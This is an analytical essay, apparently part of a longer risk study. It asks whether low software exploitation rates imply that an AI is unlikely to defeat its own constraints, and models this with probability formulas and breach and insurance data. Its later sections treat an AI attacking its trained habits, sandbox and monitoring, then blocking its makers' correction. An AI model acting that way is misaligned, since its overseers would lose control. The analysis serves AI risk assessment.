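One usable flaw can be enough for any attacker. So a system can have a high probability of failure even if the exploitation rate per flaw is low, depending on how many flaws it has and who is looking for them.

### At least one flaw

Suppose a system has *n* flaws and attackers use each one with probability *p*. Suppose also that the flaws are independent, so that learning whether attackers used one tells you nothing about the others. The chance that attackers leave a given flaw alone is 1 − *p*, and the chance that they leave all of them alone is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So the chance that they use at least one is

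1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table gives the results for three of the rates measured for software: Google's early figure, VulnCheck's and Cyentia's.

| Number of flaws | *p* = 0.23% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 10% | 46% |
| 50 | 11% | 39% | 95% |
| 100 | 21% | 63% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 50% | 95% | over 99.99% |

The chance reaches 95 percent at about 3/*p* flaws, which is 300 flaws when *p* is 1 percent and 50 when *p* is 6 percent.

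Security teams already do this calculation. FIRST's *What is EPSS?* recommends it for combining the scores of all the vulnerabilities on a server or in an organization. Risk Based Prioritization's *Grouped EPSS*, a guide for practitioners, has an example in which the chance that attackers exploit none of a group of vulnerabilities is 61.2 percent, so the chance that they exploit at least one is 38.8 percent. But an EPSS score is the chance that somebody will try to exploit a flaw somewhere, so 38.8 percent is not the chance of an attack on any particular company.

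The security researcher Dan Geer did a rougher calculation in a column for USENIX (2019), a computing association. He assumed that programmers write 100 billion new lines of code a year, with 40 flaws per thousand lines. He also assumed that one flaw in 100 is a vulnerability, that attackers turn one vulnerability in 200 into an exploit, and that the public learns of half the exploits:

10¹¹ × 0.04 × 0.01 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 100,000

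That is only one publicly known exploit per million lines of code, but a 2016 Ford pickup truck reportedly contains 150 million lines, so Geer's estimate implies 150 exploits for the truck. He says his numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but even the low end would give 15 exploits.

The rate means little without the number of flaws it applies to. A hundred flaws at 1 percent and a thousand flaws at 0.1 percent both give about a 63 percent chance that attackers use at least one, because in both cases they use one flaw on average. Dividing the same bad code into smaller flaws lowers the rate and lengthens the list, and the two changes cancel out. So anyone who applies the 1 percent rate to an AI also needs a count of its flaws, made the way people count software flaws for the CVE catalogue, and nobody has one.

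The formula also helps with an old dispute about whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos explain Geer's argument that each repair makes a system noticeably safer if flaws are sparse but hardly matters if they are dense. At an exploitation rate of 1 percent per flaw, repairing one of ten flaws lowers the chance of exploitation from 9.6 to 8.6 percent, while repairing one of 300 lowers it by about 0.05 percentage points.

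### Flaws that depend on each other

Real flaws are rarely independent. Without assuming independence, a rate of *p* per flaw implies only that the chance for a system with *n* flaws is between *p* and *np*, capped at 100 percent. For 100 flaws at 1 percent each, the chance could be anywhere from 1 to 100 percent.

The chance is near the low end when attackers tend to use many flaws or none. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and only one potential attacker, who has a 5 percent chance of attacking and would then use each flaw with probability 20 percent. The rate per flaw is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 percent, but the chance that at least one flaw is used is about 5 percent, compared with 63 percent if each flaw were used independently at that rate.

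Attacks on software also cluster over time. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the US telecommunications company's annual study of computer break-ins, analyzes about 1,000 exploited vulnerabilities over six years. The longer attackers had left a flaw alone, the less likely they were to return to it within the next 30 days. That probability fell by about half after 30 days without attacks, by half again at 90 days and by half again at around nine months. Treating each month as an independent risk would therefore be a mistake. If the 38.8 percent in the *Grouped EPSS* example were a monthly figure, doing so would give 99.7 percent for a year, which is probably too high.

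The chance is near the high end when attackers use one flaw and ignore the rest. In the earlier example of five flaws, the criminal used only flaw A, so the exploitation rate was 20 percent, but the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time. Adding 95 flaws that nobody could reach would lower the exploitation rate to 1 percent without changing the criminal's chance of success. Work-averse attackers behave much like this. Verizon likewise assumes that attackers can develop and maintain only so many exploits at once, which limits how many flaws they use but not how many victims they attack.

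Layered defenses can lower the chance a great deal. If an attacker has to get through several barriers that fail independently, the chance of getting through all of them is the product of the separate chances. Here are the results for three barriers, with attackers using each flaw at a rate of 1 percent:

| Flaws in each barrier | Chance of getting through one | Chance of getting through all three |
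|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 63% | 25% |
| 300 | 95% | 86% |

Extra barriers are most useful when each one is already fairly good. Geer notes that a good exploit may need more than one vulnerability, and he expects this to reduce the share of vulnerabilities that attackers turn into exploits.

One shared flaw can defeat every barrier, as with the seven encryption keys. If there is a 5 percent chance of such a flaw, the chance for the system with ten flaws per barrier rises from 0.09 percent to about 5.1 percent. An AI's barriers might be its trained habits, a sandbox and a monitoring system. If the AI were the attacker, it would use the same skills against each of them, so if it got through one, it would be more likely to get through the others.

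### Break-ins at real organizations

A low rate of exploitation per flaw can coexist with many successful attacks on organizations. Verizon studied more than 22,000 breaches, meaning incidents in which somebody gained access to data without permission, between November 2024 and October 2025. Leaving out those that employees caused by mistake or by misusing their access, 20,023 remained. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31 percent of these (about 6,200), up from 20 percent the year before. Phishing was the first step in 16 percent and the use of stolen or guessed passwords in 13 percent.

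That share rose while VulnCheck's exploitation ratio was falling. Both trends are possible because attackers keep using the same flaws. CISA's list had 1,526 entries in February 2026, and a research partner of Verizon had recorded attacks on 991 of them in the previous 12 months. Nearly half of those 991 came under attack on 96 percent of days, on average. Four-fifths of these persistently attacked flaws had entered the CVE database before 2024.

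An organization's risk also depends on how many flaws it has. The median organization had 16 vulnerabilities from CISA's list to patch in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Organizations fully patched 26 percent of the listed vulnerabilities found on their systems, down from 38 percent. If each of 16 flaws gave attackers an independent 1 percent chance of breaking into an organization within a year, the chance of a break-in through at least one would be 15 percent. At 0.1 percent each, it would be 1.6 percent. Nobody appears to have measured the actual chance per flaw, but Cyentia found that attacks on most exploited flaws reach very few organizations, which suggests that the chance is usually small.

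Verizon's 31 percent is the share of breaches in its data that began with an exploited vulnerability, and it shouldn't be read as an organization's chance of being breached. Tony Martin-Vegue, a cyber-risk specialist, warns against this kind of error in an appendix to the report. A break-in enters the data only if it succeeded, somebody noticed it, and one of Verizon's contributors had a usable record of it. If *B* is the yearly chance that an organization suffers a breach of the kind Verizon counted, its yearly chance of a breach that begins with an exploited vulnerability is about 0.31 × *B*. That is 1.6 percent if *B* is 5 percent and 6.2 percent if *B* is 20 percent. The report doesn't provide *B*, because it covers only organizations that suffered an incident.

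Some of the rise from 20 to 31 percent may also come from changes in the data. Verizon collected more records in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns this time, and one such campaign can add many breaches through a single flaw. The researchers acknowledge that common types of attack may be overrepresented. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that a low exploitation rate keeps whole organizations safe.

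### With and without an attacking AI

In the example of the determined attacker, the fate of all 100 flaws depended mostly on whether that attacker turned up. The equivalent question for an AI is whether the AI attacks its own constraints. The chance *P* that someone or something exploits a flaw in the system is

*P* = *a* × *q* + (1 − *a*) × *b*

Here *a* is the chance that the AI attacks its constraints, and *q* is the chance that it then finds a flaw it can use. The last term, *b*, is the chance that a flaw is exploited if the AI doesn't attack, for example by a user who tricks it or a criminal who breaks into its servers.

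The following inputs are illustrations, not estimates, and the experiments on loopholes don't give a value for *a*. Suppose *q* is 0.95, which the formula for independent flaws can produce without extreme assumptions. If an attacking AI could use each of its own flaws with probability 0.27, the share of software vulnerabilities with a functional exploit in Suciu and colleagues' data, ten flaws would give a *q* of 0.96. But *q* would be lower if the flaws were alike or if the AI's makers were likely to catch it trying to use them.

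The table gives *P* for two values of *b*.

| Chance that the AI attacks (*a*) | *P* if *b* = 0.10 | *P* if *b* = 0.01 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.355 | 0.292 | 0.063 |
| 0.02 | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.088 |

Software exploitation rates come from human attackers, so their most natural use is to estimate *b*. Cutting *b* to a tenth barely changes the result for someone who expects the AI to attack. It changes the result a lot only for someone who already considers an attack very unlikely, and who was not predicting near-certain doom anyway.

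The probability *b* applies to the whole system, so it depends on the number of flaws as well as the rate per flaw. Ten independent flaws at 1 percent each give a *b* of about 0.10. Using the 1 percent rate as *b* assumes that the AI has only one flaw.

Changes in *q* affect *P* much more. With *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.10, halving *q* lowers *P* from 0.865 to about 0.44. The argument from exploitation rates would therefore be a strong reply to the pessimists if a low rate for software showed that *q* is low.

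### The rate as evidence about *q*

One hypothesis about flaws in general is that *q* is high, so a capable and persistent attacker nearly always finds a usable flaw. The other is that *q* is low, so most flaws are unusable by any attacker. The low exploitation rate is evidence for whichever hypothesis makes it more likely, and the strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods.

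If most flaws are dead ends, a low rate is almost inevitable, so its likelihood is about 1.0. If most systems have flaws that a capable attacker could use, a low rate would still be unsurprising, because human attackers skip flaws that don't pay. Suppose its likelihood in that case is 0.9. For someone who began with no preference between the hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that *q* is low:

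(0.5 × 1.0) / (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.53

So the exploitation rate moves this person from 50 to 53 percent. Someone who began at 10 percent would move to about 11.

The effect on *P* is just as small. Suppose a high *q* is 0.95, a low *q* is 0.20, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.01. Averaged over the two hypotheses, *P* falls from 0.519 before considering the exploitation rate to 0.501 afterwards.

The 0.9 is a judgement, and someone who doubts the economic explanation could choose a lower number:

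| Likelihood of a low rate if *q* is high | Probability that *q* is low, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 91% |

A figure as low as 0.1 would be hard to defend. It would mean that if capable attackers could nearly always find a way in, we should expect human criminals to have used far more flaws than they have. The evidence on exploit kits and the reuse of old exploits suggests we should not expect this, and a shortage of people who can write good exploits would also keep the exploitation rate low.

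Skilled attackers who keep working on one system would provide better evidence about *q*. Practitioners' reports that good penetration testers nearly always get in are evidence of this kind. Suppose the probability of such reports is 0.9 if *q* is high and 0.2 if it is low. Starting from even odds, they would reduce the probability that *q* is low to 18 percent. This is a much bigger change than the exploitation rate produces, and in the opposite direction. But the reports are informal and concern company networks, which may be easier to break into than a well-designed sandbox.

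Tests could also support the optimists. If expert teams spent months trying to defeat one AI system's constraints and failed, that would be evidence of a low *q* for attackers of their ability, but weaker evidence about an AI more capable than the testers.

### Exploited does not mean catastrophic

Every value of *P* so far is the chance that a flaw is exploited, and most exploited flaws do limited harm. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) examined about 70,000 US cyber insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. About 38,000 of the claims had recorded losses. Of those, half had losses above $83,000, the top 10 percent above $920,000, and the top 2.5 percent above $5 million.

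Even the extreme cases were usually survivable. Among businesses with less than $25 million in revenue, losses in the top 2.5 percent of cases were more than 7 percent of a year's revenue. For larger companies, that figure didn't go above 2 percent.

The study probably understates the losses in the claims it covers, because policies have limits and exclude some kinds of harm. It also leaves out claims for which insurers paid nothing, and those incidents were probably smaller. Attacks and serious bugs in widely shared software made up only 2 percent of claims but were costly, with a median loss of about $253,000 and losses above $100 million in the top 2.5 percent. An alignment flaw shared by many copies of a model might be closer to these cases than to a typical break-in.

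To get from exploitation to catastrophe, each case needs its own probability of catastrophic harm. Let *h*₁ be the chance of catastrophe once an attacking AI has used a flaw, and *h*₂ the chance once somebody else has:

*a* × *q* × *h*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *b* × *h*₂

The two could be very different. A user who gets a chatbot to break a rule usually wants one forbidden answer, while an AI that defeats its constraints may then stop its makers from correcting it. For example, if *a* = 0.3, *q* = 0.95, *h*₁ = 0.5 and *h*₂ = 0.01, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1432 when *b* is 0.10 and 0.1426 when *b* is 0.01. The exploitation rate for human attackers hardly affects the result because nearly all the risk comes from the AI.

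Someone who shares Rohin Shah's hope that AIs will first fail in ways people can learn from might put *h*₁ much lower. At 0.02, with *b* at 0.10, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 0.6 percent. Pessimists expect *h*₁ to be high because they doubt that people could recover after a far more capable AI had escaped their control. Insurance claims don't help settle that disagreement, since the attackers behind them were people, mostly ones who wanted money.
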